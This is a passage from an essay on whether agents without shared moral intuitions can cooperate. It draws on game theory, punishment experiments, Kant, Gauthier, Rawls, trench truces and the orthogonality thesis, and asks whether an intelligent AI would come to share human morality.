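People may misjudge such anonymous games because their minds evolved in groups whose members knew each other. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby raised this doubt, according to the British Psychological Society, pointing out that anonymous punishment would have been rare or unknown in ancestral groups. He was responding to a follow-up study by Henrich's team, in which people in every society punished more often when sharing was less equal. The societies most willing to punish unfairness also gave the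 most. If Tooby is right, people's anger at unfairness is real, but the games may exaggerate how often they act on it towards strangers.

### Punishing the generous

Fehr and Gächter's results suggest that shared anger can keep a group cooperating, as long as people direct it at cheats. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran almost the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each group kept the same members for ten rounds, and players could pay one token to take three from another member.

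In every city, some students punished people who had given at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and heaviest in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, students punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). The table gives average contributions out of 20 for six of the cities.

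| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Letting students punish one another raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. How cooperative the students were to begin with does not fully explain these gaps. Without punishment, students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston, and students in Melbourne gave the least. Contributions differed more between cities when students could punish one another.

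Revenge is a likely reason. Students who lost tokens to punishers in one round spent more in the next on punishing people who gave as much as they did or more. They did not know who had punished them, but the generous members of the group were the obvious suspects. Other possible motives include dislike of do-gooders who make everyone else look bad and a wish to push a decent contributor into giving even more.

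Anger at free riders varied much less from city to city than antisocial punishment, which supports the view that people widely share this anger. But people also share a resentment of being punished, and the two feelings conflict when a free rider thinks he did nothing wrong. Antisocial punishment was weaker in countries where people strongly condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where they trust the police and the courts. This is a correlation across 16 groups of undergraduates, so it can't show whether good institutions calm the urge for revenge or calmer people build better institutions. But it suggests that anger at cheats helps cooperation most where people already agree about what counts as cheating and who may punish it.

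### Compatriots first

All the students in a group came from the same city, but trade between strangers often crosses a border. People may then feel they owe the other side less. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18,411 people in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*. Each person played 12 prisoner's dilemmas online, each with a different partner and without learning what the partner had done. A player had 10 units and could give any number to the partner, who would receive double. A sympathy weight of one half is enough to make giving worthwhile here, which is less than the merchants' trade requires.

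Players sometimes learned that their partner was a compatriot, sometimes that the partner came from another named country, and sometimes nothing about the partner's nationality. On average they gave away 41 per cent of their units. They gave more to compatriots than to other partners in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. This favouritism did not depend on how rich the country was or how well its courts worked, and it was about the same whether or not players expected their choices to appear online under a pseudonym.

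The favouritism was also small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and people differed far more within countries than between them. Most of the choices were hypothetical, which might have made people more generous than they would be with real money. But in Brazil, India and Poland, Romano and colleagues paid a random part of the sample according to their choices, and these people behaved much like the rest.

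Players seemed to favour their compatriots rather than try to hurt foreigners, though the game gave them no real way to hurt anyone. They also expected compatriots to give more, and those who expected this more strongly showed more favouritism. A stag hunt, where people cooperate only if they are confident enough that others will, would produce the same pattern. If a merchant with a conscience is 70 per cent sure of her compatriots and 60 per cent sure of foreigners, and her threshold for delivering lies between the two, she will deliver to every compatriot and to no foreigner, even if she wishes them all equally well. A small difference in trust can therefore matter a lot when people are close to the threshold.

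People still deal with foreigners despite this. A later study, *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, notes that cross-border trade has reached an unprecedented scale. Traders must be relying on something besides fellow feeling.

### Things that are not for sale

Some moral intuitions lead people to reject certain deals whatever the terms. A family might sell its house but be furious at an offer to buy a grandmother's grave. Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for things, religious or not, that people refuse to trade for money or comfort.

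In an ordinary negotiation, adding money to an offer makes it easier to accept. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported in 2007 that money can have the opposite effect when a compromise involves sacred values. In their work on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, offers of money hardened people's opposition to compromise. *What Sustains Wars*, which draws on later research into the most committed fighters, also warns that trying to buy them off "could well backfire".

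*Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada* summarises the conditions under which Atran found that people react this way. A position has to mark who belongs to the group, and people have to identify strongly with the group and feel that it is under threat. They may then treat an invitation to negotiate as part of the threat and hold their position more firmly. On everyday matters, the same people compromise and listen to evidence.

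*Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* also reports that young Israeli Jews' support for violence depended more on what the violence meant for their sense of justice than on whether it would improve their situation. The finding comes from one age group in one long conflict and, as the study notes, needs to be tested elsewhere.

Sacred values can help people cooperate within a group. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a largely speculative paper on status and identity, says these values increase trust within groups and make groups less willing to compromise with each other. It also warns against blaming religion alone for conflict, since disputes over power, money and land usually underlie the sacred language and would exist without it.

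A shared moral intuition can make cooperation harder. For example, two peoples may agree that holy ground is not for sale. If both consider the same hill holy, this agreement makes it harder for them to reach a settlement.

### Greene's two problems

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene offers a general explanation of such conflicts in *Moral Tribes* (2013). He argues that moral intuitions evolved to solve the problem of "Me" against "Us", in which each member of a group gains by being selfish but everyone loses if all are selfish. Guilt, loyalty and anger at free riders deal with this problem fairly well, but they did not evolve to solve the problem of "Us" against "Them", in which each group has its own rules for living together and finds them obviously right.

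Greene illustrates this with a story about several tribes of herders who live around a forest. One tribe divides its land into private plots, another shares its land and animals, and each arrangement works well enough at home. Then the forest burns down, grass grows in its place, and all the tribes move in. They fight, even though they all have morals. The tribe that shares everything sees fencing off a plot as theft, and the tribe with private plots thinks the same of letting sheep wander onto one. Each side feels the anger people feel towards cheats, which makes the fight worse.

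The research on sacred values fits Greene's account well. The favouritism that Romano and colleagues found fits it less closely, because people gave a good deal to foreigners and only somewhat more to compatriots. The results from Muscat and Athens are harder for him to explain, because the students there faced a problem of "Me" against "Us" in groups drawn from a single city, and their intuitions did not solve it. Many quarrels between groups can also arise without a difference in morals. Both sides may accept that whoever started a fight is to blame, and each may sincerely believe that the other started it.

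Greene compares the mind to a camera, which has automatic settings for common situations and a manual mode for unusual ones. His remedy is for people to trust their intuitions when they are tempted to be selfish within their own group, but to switch to manual mode when groups clash. They should then work out which arrangement would have the best consequences, counting everybody's happiness equally. This is utilitarianism, though Greene prefers to call it deep pragmatism. He thinks happiness can serve as a common currency because people in every tribe care about it, whatever else they value. Herders who can't agree on who has a right to the new pasture could still ask how many families would go hungry under each plan.

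Critics object that this remedy rests on intuitions too. It assumes that happiness is good, which few people would deny, and that a stranger's happiness counts as much as one's own child's, which a great many would reject. It can also require acts that feel wrong, such as pushing a man off a bridge to save five others, which about half of the participants in the trolley study across 42 countries would not do. Greene replies that the reluctance to push comes partly from the use of physical force, which on reflection should not matter. But whether physical force should matter is itself a moral judgement, and a critic may not share Greene's.

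Greene can accept much of this, because he claims only that utilitarianism starts from things all sides already care about to some extent, not that it is true independently of what people care about. A common currency needs no deeper foundation as long as people accept it. In practice, though, the people who most need one may refuse to use it. Someone who takes an offer of money for holy ground as an insult will probably not respond much better to a calculation of how much happiness each side would gain from the land.

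Greene's currency also works only between parties who each want some happiness, for themselves or others. Every human tribe does, but a paperclip maximiser does not, so any deal with the maximiser would have to rest on something else.

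## Cooperation between parties who do not share a morality

Guilt about cheating and anger at cheats help people cooperate, but the argument about AI depends on the stronger claim that cooperation is impossible without these feelings. Philosophers have looked for a substitute for centuries, mostly because they doubted that people were good enough to cooperate without one.

### A nation of devils

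In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argues that the problem of setting up a state can be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". He is answering the objection that a republic would need a nation of angels, because selfish people could never keep up such a demanding form of government. The devils all need laws to survive, but each would secretly like to be exempt. They have to find a constitution under which their selfish aims check one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no such aims. Kant thinks this requires understanding how selfish people act, but not improving their characters. He adds that a good constitution may produce good morals, but not the reverse.

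The merchants' trade illustrates his point. If a court fined every merchant 3 for failing to deliver, a merchant who kept her goods would get 2 when the other delivered and −1 when the other didn't. If she delivered, she would get 3 and 0 in those same cases. Even a devil would therefore deliver, because delivering is better whatever the other merchant does.

Kant's solution for a nation of devils is hard to carry out because devils would also have to run the court. A devil judge would take bribes, and a devil constable would avoid the work of pursuing offenders. Kant could answer that the state should appoint other devils to watch these officials and reward those who expose misconduct, but he does not develop this answer. He says only that people are capable of organising a state well. His solution also covers only public conduct, so a devil who is certain that nobody will find out will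 still cheat.

States have no court above them, so Kant relied on trade to keep the peace. He thought the spirit of commerce would sooner or later take hold everywhere and lead states to prevent wars "without any moral urge". The states of Europe traded heavily with one another in 1914 and went to war anyway, so a shared interest in trade is not always enough.

### The chance of meeting again

Repeated dealings can partly replace the court in enforcing agreements. Suppose the two merchants trade every season, with a chance *d* after each trade that they will meet again. Each delivers until the other cheats, and never delivers again after that. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the grim strategy and lists it among the strategies that punish players who fail to cooperate.

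A merchant who cheats today gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. At every later meeting she gets 2 instead of 3, a loss of 1. Cheating therefore pays unless she expects at least two more meetings on average. The expected number of later meetings is *d*/(1 − *d*), which reaches 2 when *d* is two thirds. The same condition can be written as

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2/3.

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains over honest trade, and the bottom is what she gains over a meeting in which both cheat. (That two thirds turns up once more is again a coincidence.)

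This calculation does not depend on guilt or sympathy. It holds for any agent that values later payoffs as much as present ones, though an impatient agent would need a higher chance of meeting again.

The merchants still need some trust, because never delivering is also stable. If the chance of another meeting is always nine in ten, they can expect ten meetings. If both follow the grim rule, each gets 30 in total. If one follows it and the other never delivers, the first gets 18 and the second 23. If neither ever delivers, each gets 20. These totals make the choice a stag hunt, and following the rule is worthwhile for a merchant who is more than two ninths (about 22 per cent) sure that her partner will follow it too. In a single meeting, a merchant with guilt worth 3 had to be two thirds sure. Expecting many more meetings can therefore make up for having no conscience, and it also reduces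 the trust each side needs.

The prospect of future trade does not determine which arrangement the merchants should settle on. Under the folk theorem, if the future matters enough, almost any pattern of play can be stable as long as each player gets more than she could secure alone. One merchant might deliver every time and the other only three times in four, and the exploited merchant would still do slightly better than with no trade at all. If both know which meeting will be the last, neither has a reason to deliver then. That leaves them no reason to deliver at the meeting before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. The chapter does not treat an uncertain end date as a satisfactory solution, since so many outcomes then become possible.

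### Choosing to be trustworthy

Courts and repeated dealings can't help the two strangers with closed crates who will never meet again. Gauthier (1983) claims in *The Incompleat Egoist* that even here a self-interested agent has reason to become honest.

Gauthier's egoist is anyone who always takes the action that best serves his own values, selfish or not. Such an agent can't do better in any single choice, but his way of choosing affects which choices other people offer him. Gauthier compares him with a conditional cooperator, who cooperates when she expects her partner to and defects when she doesn't. If merchants can read each other's dispositions, two conditional cooperators will trade and get 3 each. An egoist who meets one gets only 2, because she recognizes him and keeps her goods. Anyone who could choose a disposition purely for its results would therefore choose hers. Gauthier calls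 this choice "the egoist's last act as an egoist", because anyone who makes it will from then on pass up the 5 available from defecting against a cooperator.

Gauthier grants that people misread one another, and that these mistakes could make the disposition disadvantageous. The merchants' payoffs determine how good their judgement has to be. Suppose half of all merchants are conditional cooperators. Two cooperators who meet recognise each other nine times in ten, and an egoist who meets a cooperator fools her one time in ten. In all other cases both merchants keep their goods. Cooperators then average 2.35 per meeting and egoists 2.15. If cooperators recognise each other only eight times in ten and egoists fool them two times in ten, the averages are 2.2 and 2.3, so egoists do better. With these payoffs, cooperators do better only if the rate at which they recognise each other is more than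 five times the rate at which egoists fool them. If only one merchant in ten is a cooperator, it has to be more than 21 times that rate.

These figures support an objection in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994), which argues that Gauthier's case may hold only for a single rational agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers. A newcomer benefits from becoming a cooperator among cooperators, but not among egoists.

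An egoist might also pretend to have reformed. Gauthier answers that the pretence may fail because others are too good at detecting it, or because keeping it up is too much of a strain. That may be true of most people, but an agent that felt no strain and had no facial expressions to reveal the pretence would have less reason to reform.

The most disputed step is the one from choosing a disposition to acting on it. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises the argument as two claims. It is rational to acquire the disposition because of what it brings, and once an agent has it, it is also rational to act on it towards similar agents. A critic can accept the first claim and reject the second. Once the other merchant's full crate is on its way, keeping the salt still brings 5. Becoming the kind of person who ignores this may have been useful even if ignoring it now is not rational.

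Gauthier changed his mind about these questions twice. In 1967 he wrote that someone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one, and in the 1983 lecture he said he had been wrong. Much later he gave up the idea that an action is rational only if it serves the agent's values best. Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected writings, describes the view that replaced it. On this view, rational agents should look for outcomes where nobody could gain more without someone else losing. A true cooperator also treats her promise as a reason in itself, much as a true friend does not help only for what she will get out of it.

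Treating a promise as a reason in itself looks a lot like ordinary honesty, so this could be read as a retreat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier did not mean to give his agents any motive besides self-interest, and only changed what it means to act rationally on it. But then the argument no longer shows that an agent who reasons in the usual way, by maximising, would deliver the salt.

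Gauthier thought in 1983 that, because there are usually many ways to cooperate, partners can foresee each other's choices only if those choices follow "widely shared principles". He expected the principles to include telling the truth and keeping promises. But he wanted to derive them from what each party gains, and he suspected that much of traditional morality was a mixture with no single rationale. In this report's terms, his cooperators need shared norms but could reach them without shared moral intuitions.

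### How different values can help

Parties can gain from trade when each wants the other's goods more than its own, and differences in values can produce such gains on a large scale. Suppose two countries each hold half of a valley's farmland and half of its ore. The first values all the farmland at 8 and all the ore at 2, while the second values the farmland at 2 and the ore at 8. Each country's holdings are worth 4 + 1 = 5 to it. If the first trades its ore for the second's farmland, each will have holdings it values at 8. If both had valued the farmland at 8 and the ore at 2, the total would have been 10 however they divided the valley, and neither could have gained except at the other's expense.

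A country can still be tempted to cheat on the swap. Suppose the swap is a lease that the countries renew each year. A country that takes the other's half and keeps its own gets 9, while the cheated country gets 4. This is a mild prisoner's dilemma. The cheat gains only 1 this year, because it hardly wants the half it keeps, and loses 3 in every later year. Cooperation can therefore hold if the chance of another year is at least (9 − 8)/(9 − 5), or one quarter.

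The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to moral disagreement in *Moral Trade* (2015). A moral trade is a trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, one friend thinks eating meat is wrong but sees no strong duty to give to the poor, while the other thinks the reverse. The second agrees to give up meat if the first gives part of her income to charity. Both then believe the deal has made the world better, though for different reasons.

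Ord points out that such trades need trust. The charitable friend could secretly eat bacon, or might have been planning to give up meat anyway. Ord's example involves friends, who presumably think that agreements are binding. It shows that parties can gain a lot without shared values, but leaves open how they would manage without shared norms. Not all differences help, either. The two violin collectors had nothing to trade, and people who hold a thing sacred may refuse a swap even if its terms look excellent.

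### Truces between the trenches

Formal examples can only show that cooperation without a common morality is possible. The best-known attempt to show that it happens is Axelrod's *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). It describes how opposing soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War held back from killing one another, often for long periods and against orders. Axelrod relied on a study by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had read diaries and letters from nearly all of the 57 British divisions.

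Axelrod treats the quiet parts of the front as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players were battalions of about a thousand men, dug in 100 to 400 yards apart. Each battalion gained by weakening the enemy, who might attack in the next big battle, but both preferred quiet to a steady exchange of losses. Because the same units faced each other for weeks, either could retaliate if the other broke the truce.

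Many truces began without any agreement. Both sides fetched their rations after dark, and the quiet at that hour became a habit. Heavy rain stopped the fighting, which sometimes did not resume when the weather cleared. Soldiers also arranged truces by shouting, but relied on unspoken understandings after their commanders began to court-martial them for it. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, to show what they could do if provoked. A British officer wrote that his men rarely used rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and those leaving explained the local arrangements to their replacements. In one sector the British fired a gun at the same target at seven every evening, so punctually that curious Germans crept out to watch the shell burst.

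The high command ended the truces without quite intending to, by ordering raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could shoot to miss, but they couldn't fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties. Each raid provoked revenge, and the two sides no longer knew what to expect from each other.

Moral intuitions were present in the trenches. The soldiers shared much of their culture, and the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* notes that some of the cooperation happened on a holy day that both sides kept. After one salvo landed during a friendly exchange of shouts, a German from a Saxon unit climbed onto his parapet to apologise, said he hoped nobody was hurt and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod thinks the apology expressed regret at a breach of trust, not just a wish to avoid retaliation. In his view, such feelings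 developed from the restraint, because men who had spared each other for weeks began to care about each other.

If he has the order right, the truces did not need goodwill to begin. *The Christmas Truce* (Crocker, 2016) gives some support to this. Crocker finds that the 1914 truce arose from the soldiers' professionalism and the conditions of static trench warfare, rather than from defiance of the war. But all these men already understood what it meant to apologise and to break faith, so their behaviour can't show what would have happened between two armies that lacked those ideas.

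A different objection is that the soldiers faced no dilemma. In *Methodology as ideology*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2008) argues that holding fire immediately lowered a soldier's own risk. On the website Good Authority, he adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get their men to shoot at all, and that the political scientist Joanne Gowa made the same criticism in 1986. If he is right, the soldiers were like the beekeeper and his neighbour, neither of whom could gain by cheating. The snipers' displays count somewhat against him, since soldiers would hardly have bothered with them if they had thought the enemy had no reason to shoot. Still, the case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests that people cooperate when they could gain by cheating.

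### Fish and corporations

Fish make a clearer test, because few people think they make moral judgements. The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, called its clients, which hold still and may let it work inside their mouths. Both benefit, but the cleaner prefers to eat the client's protective mucus. A client that loses mucus flinches and may then chase the cleaner or swim off to another one.

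In *Punishment and Partner Switching Cause Cooperative Behaviour in a Cleaning Mutualism* (2005), the biologists Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested whether these reactions deter cleaners from cheating. They fed captive cleaners from plates that held prawn, which the fish prefer, and flakes. When eating prawn, which stood for cheating, made the plate withdraw or chase the fish, the cleaners learnt to eat more of the flakes despite their preference.

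Cooperation as defined here therefore doesn't require moral intuitions on either side. But the wrasse and its clients have adapted to each other over many generations, and their exchange is narrow. A client doesn't have to work out what a cleaner wants or whether it understood the terms. People who deal with an unfamiliar kind of agent have no such history with it.

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) points out that people already deal with highly capable agents that have no feelings and whose aims differ from theirs, such as governments, companies and other organisations. A company can plan, make a contract and keep it, though its inner workings are often too opaque for anyone to say how it reached a decision. People manage these dealings partly through institutions that resist such organisations. Railton says this has brought a fair amount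 of progress but is still a work in progress.

He draws on this case to suggest that an artificial agent might take part in what he calls social-contract reasoning, negotiating terms that benefit all sides and then holding itself to them. To do this, it would need to regulate its own behaviour, represent what others want and know, and form agreements or conventions. He says feelings such as guilt and loyalty greatly help people live by rules but do not seem to be necessary.

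Corporations are less alien than this comparison implies. People run them, and an employee may feel guilty when the company breaks a contract, or may refuse an order or report a fraud because it feels wrong. The laws that companies obey also depend on judges and voters, who have moral intuitions of their own.

But Railton also reports that in games of trust, no known human community is made up mostly of people who play the strategy economists would call rational, and that the communities that work together best depart from it the most. He expects little from agents that only calculate their own advantage. The artificial agents he hopes for would not need to feel anything, but they would give some weight to other parties' goals for their own sake, which Kant did not require of his devils.

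### Rules without a common goal

If people can deal with agents as different from themselves as corporations, perhaps human societies never depended on moral agreement as much as it seems. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) defend a view of this kind in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that societies work even though their members want incompatible things and no amount of argument will change that. In their view, societies hold together because they have ways to settle conflicts, above all a shared sense of what is appropriate. They reject the idea that a society has some deep common objective and that every quarrel within it is at bottom a misunderstanding.

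On this account, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. A sanction is any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a frown to a ban. A norm exists when people conventionally sanction some behaviour among strangers in general. Norms can be explicit, like laws, or implicit, like how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people can judge in a given case but could not state as a rule.

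These definitions don't mention right and wrong, and Leibo and colleagues stress that norms are often arbitrary. Someone can follow a rule about queues because others glare at him when he breaks it, even if he and they agree about nothing else.

The theory's weak point is that somebody has to impose the sanctions, usually at some loss to themselves, and in the experiments on punishment people did so largely out of anger. In Muscat and Athens people punished the generous as well as the selfish, and cooperation did not improve. Leibo and colleagues can reply, perhaps rightly, that rules about who may punish whom are conventions too, and that those cities lacked a good one for the game. But every society they could point to consists of people with moral emotions, so there is much better evidence that conventions can work among agents with different goals than among agents with no moral intuitions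 at all. They also admit that norms can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. A convention of taking revenge, for example, sustains itself just as a convention of queuing does.

### When the balance shifts

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls doubted that a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps because it currently serves its interests, would last. He compared it to a treaty between two states that would each pursue their own aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. His example was the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century. Both sides thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, and they tolerated each other only because neither could win. If either had become dominant, it would have had no further reason to tolerate the other.

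The same is true of the merchants. Suppose their chance of meeting again falls from nine in ten to one in two, perhaps because one of them is thinking of moving away. Their trade collapses because the chance is now below two thirds, even though neither has become a worse person. Kant gives a similar warning in *Perpetual Peace*. The first article of his imagined treaty rules out any peace in which a party secretly keeps back grounds for a future war, because that would be only a truce.

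In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also worried that if bargaining power alone decides the terms of cooperation, each party receives a share according to its "threat advantage", and those who can't threaten anyone may get very little.

John Rawls thought a lasting peace needs an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the same basic rules for moral reasons from its own outlook. A Catholic might support toleration because God wants faith to be free, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Both would continue to support it even if their own side grew stronger. This condition is demanding, but less so than a shared morality, because the groups have to agree only on the rules and can have different reasons for them.

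Defenders of self-interested cooperation can reasonably answer part of this objection. A balance between parties need not be fragile, and a good constitution largely serves to preserve it when one side gains a temporary advantage. Moral commitments can also fail to sustain cooperation. In the trenches, soldiers' sense of duty to dead comrades drove the revenge after each raid and helped end the truces.

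Rawls also allowed that people who accept a modus vivendi out of caution may come to value its rules after living under them for a long time. Their children may never learn that the rules began as a truce. Axelrod described a similar change happening within months in the trenches of the First World War, where opposing soldiers who had stopped shooting to save themselves ended up apologising to each other. But this can only happen if cooperation changes what the parties want. An agent whose final goal stayed fixed could keep a truce indefinitely and still be ready to break it as soon as doing so served that goal.

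## Would any intelligent agent come to share our morality?

A sufficiently intelligent agent might not keep its final goal fixed. A paperclip maximiser might think about paperclips long enough to see that they aren't worth a single human life, and come to want something better. Some philosophers expect any highly intelligent agent to reason its way to morality like this. If they are right, the argument about AI fails at its second premise, that intelligence does not guarantee moral intuitions. The agent would not need intuitions in the strict sense, because a slow proof that cheating is wrong would work as well, as long as the agent acted on it.

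To share our morality, an intelligent agent would have to learn that cheating and killing are wrong, and also be motivated by that knowledge. The knowledge alone isn't enough, since most swindlers know that cheating is wrong and do it anyway.

### Reason, bees and pebbles

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A man can work out by reasoning that a bridge is rotten, but he stays off it because he doesn't want to fall. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's own finger. He wasn't recommending this preference, but he thought someone could have it without being wrong about any fact or making a logical error, so more facts and better logic would not change his preference.

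Charles Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect came close to a human's, but he did not expect that conscience to match ours. If people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871), unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Presumably they would feel as sure that these killings were right as Haidt's listeners felt that the brother and sister who slept together had done wrong.

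Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is a story about a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles. Its members can't say what makes a heap correct, though they agree about the small ones. A leader named Biko once declared a heap of 91 pebbles correct, and his followers built many more, until educated opinion slowly turned against heaps of that size. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over whether heaps of 1957 were correct. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even the side that favoured heaps of 1957 conceded.

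The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, though the story never explains this. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect. The pebble sorters are about to build AI, and most of them aren't worried, because they think a mind that clever "would see at a glance" which heaps are right. Among the animals they know, the cleverer ones do build better heaps. Their ape-like cousins build only heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, while fish build none.

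A reader who notices that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles is in the same position as that AI. She can tell correct heaps from incorrect ones better than any pebble sorter, but she doesn't want to spend her life piling up pebbles, and no further information would make her want to.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the modern version of this idea the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so someone who can plan a perfect bank robbery counts as intelligent.

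Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not be able to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice.

The claim that an intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist is different from the claims that people could build one and that they are likely to. The orthogonality thesis is only the first claim. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong also argues for the second. He says that if people can build AIs of human intelligence at all, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. Neither argument shows how likely any of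 these goals is. Bostrom wrote that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with humanlike values, but this was before developers began training AI systems on vast amounts of human writing.

Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without desire supports the thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that a promise is binding, could motivate an agent on their own, the agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them. It might also be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs.

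### The realist's reply

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist who expects AI to become moral needs three premises: that such moral facts exist, that a mind able to discover mathematics could discover them, and that a mind that discovered them would act on them.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares morality with mathematics, where a person, an AI and an extraterrestrial will all reach the same result if the proof is correct. If moral truths are real in the same way, she thinks there is a decent chance that people and AIs will agree about them. She doesn't claim certainty, because it remains open what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them.

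A realist can add that examples like the paperclip maximiser prove very little. Nobody would expect a superintelligence to reason brilliantly about everything else but deny evolution, though such a mind is just as easy to imagine, because a mind that reasons well in general will probably correct its mistakes. The realist sees no reason why it should have a blind spot about morality alone.

One answer is that a paperclip maximiser might make just as many paperclips if it were wrong about morality. By contrast, it will make fewer if it gets its sums wrong, and if it denies evolution, it will keep failing to predict drug resistance in bacteria. It does need to know what people believe about right and wrong in order to predict their behaviour, but it can do this equally well whether those beliefs are true or false. It might still discover moral truths out of curiosity, or by accident while studying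 something else, but its goal doesn't give it a reason to look for them, as it does for mathematical truths.

### Did evolution care about moral truth?

People may have been in a similar position, because natural selection favoured those who left descendants, whether or not their moral beliefs were true. The philosopher Sharon Street turned this into a well-known argument against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from judgements that most people make, such as that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, or that a person should repay those who have treated her well. Natural selection would favour these judgements, because creatures who felt called on to attack their young, for example, would have left few descendants.

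Street grants that culture and reflection have also shaped what people think. She supposes that selection acted mainly on cruder tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's sense that it should help another that has groomed it. But if those tendencies had been different, our considered judgements would have been too. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that killing another man's children was right.

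The realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures are related to the moral facts. If they aren't related at all, it would be an astonishing coincidence if evolution had led us to true moral judgements, like a boat drifting on the wind and tides and happening to reach Bermuda. Street argues that thinking harder doesn't solve this, because people can only test a moral judgement against their other moral judgements, which evolution has also shaped.

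Street treats the alternative view, that our ancestors survived better because they could grasp moral truths, as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a simpler one is better. A tendency to repay help was useful because it made people repay help, just as the reflex of pulling a hand away from a hot surface is useful because it moves the hand. This explanation works equally well whether or not people really ought to repay help. She concludes that no values exist independently of what creatures value.

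Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this kind of argument with an example about a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one baobab species is native to Australia), but you no longer have any grounds for it.

One realist answer, developed by the philosopher David Enoch, is that evolution could have led people to judgements that match moral truths without this being a coincidence, even if our ancestors never grasped a moral truth. Suppose survival is usually good. Evolution pushed people towards judgements that helped them survive, so it also pushed them, roughly, towards judgements that favour something good. The objection is that "survival is good" is itself a moral claim, and the debunking argument puts moral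 claims in doubt. But according to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that debunking only works if it leads to scepticism about everything. For example, nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without trusting some of their senses, yet most people still trust their eyesight.

This seems a reasonable defence of human moral knowledge. It gives much less reason to expect moral knowledge in an AI, because on Enoch's account a history of selection for survival connects people to the moral facts. The paperclip maximiser has no such history. It probably wants to survive too, but only to make more paperclips.

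Some realists can be more hopeful. Dale and Saad mention an argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer that evolution undermines selfish values but not the idea that everyone's good matters equally. It is hard to see why natural selection would have favoured that idea, so perhaps people reached it by reasoning. If so, a mind with no evolutionary past might reach it too.

### The consistent Caligula

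An AI that learns the moral facts may still not act on them. Sekatskaya distinguishes between recognising an obligation and being unable to do otherwise. People often break moral laws, which they could not do if those laws were like the laws of physics. She also says that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow the moral truths it discovers, whatever its designers want. These two claims are consistent only if a "genuine moral agent" is by definition motivated by morality, and in that case the argument doesn't show that an intelligent AI would be such an agent.

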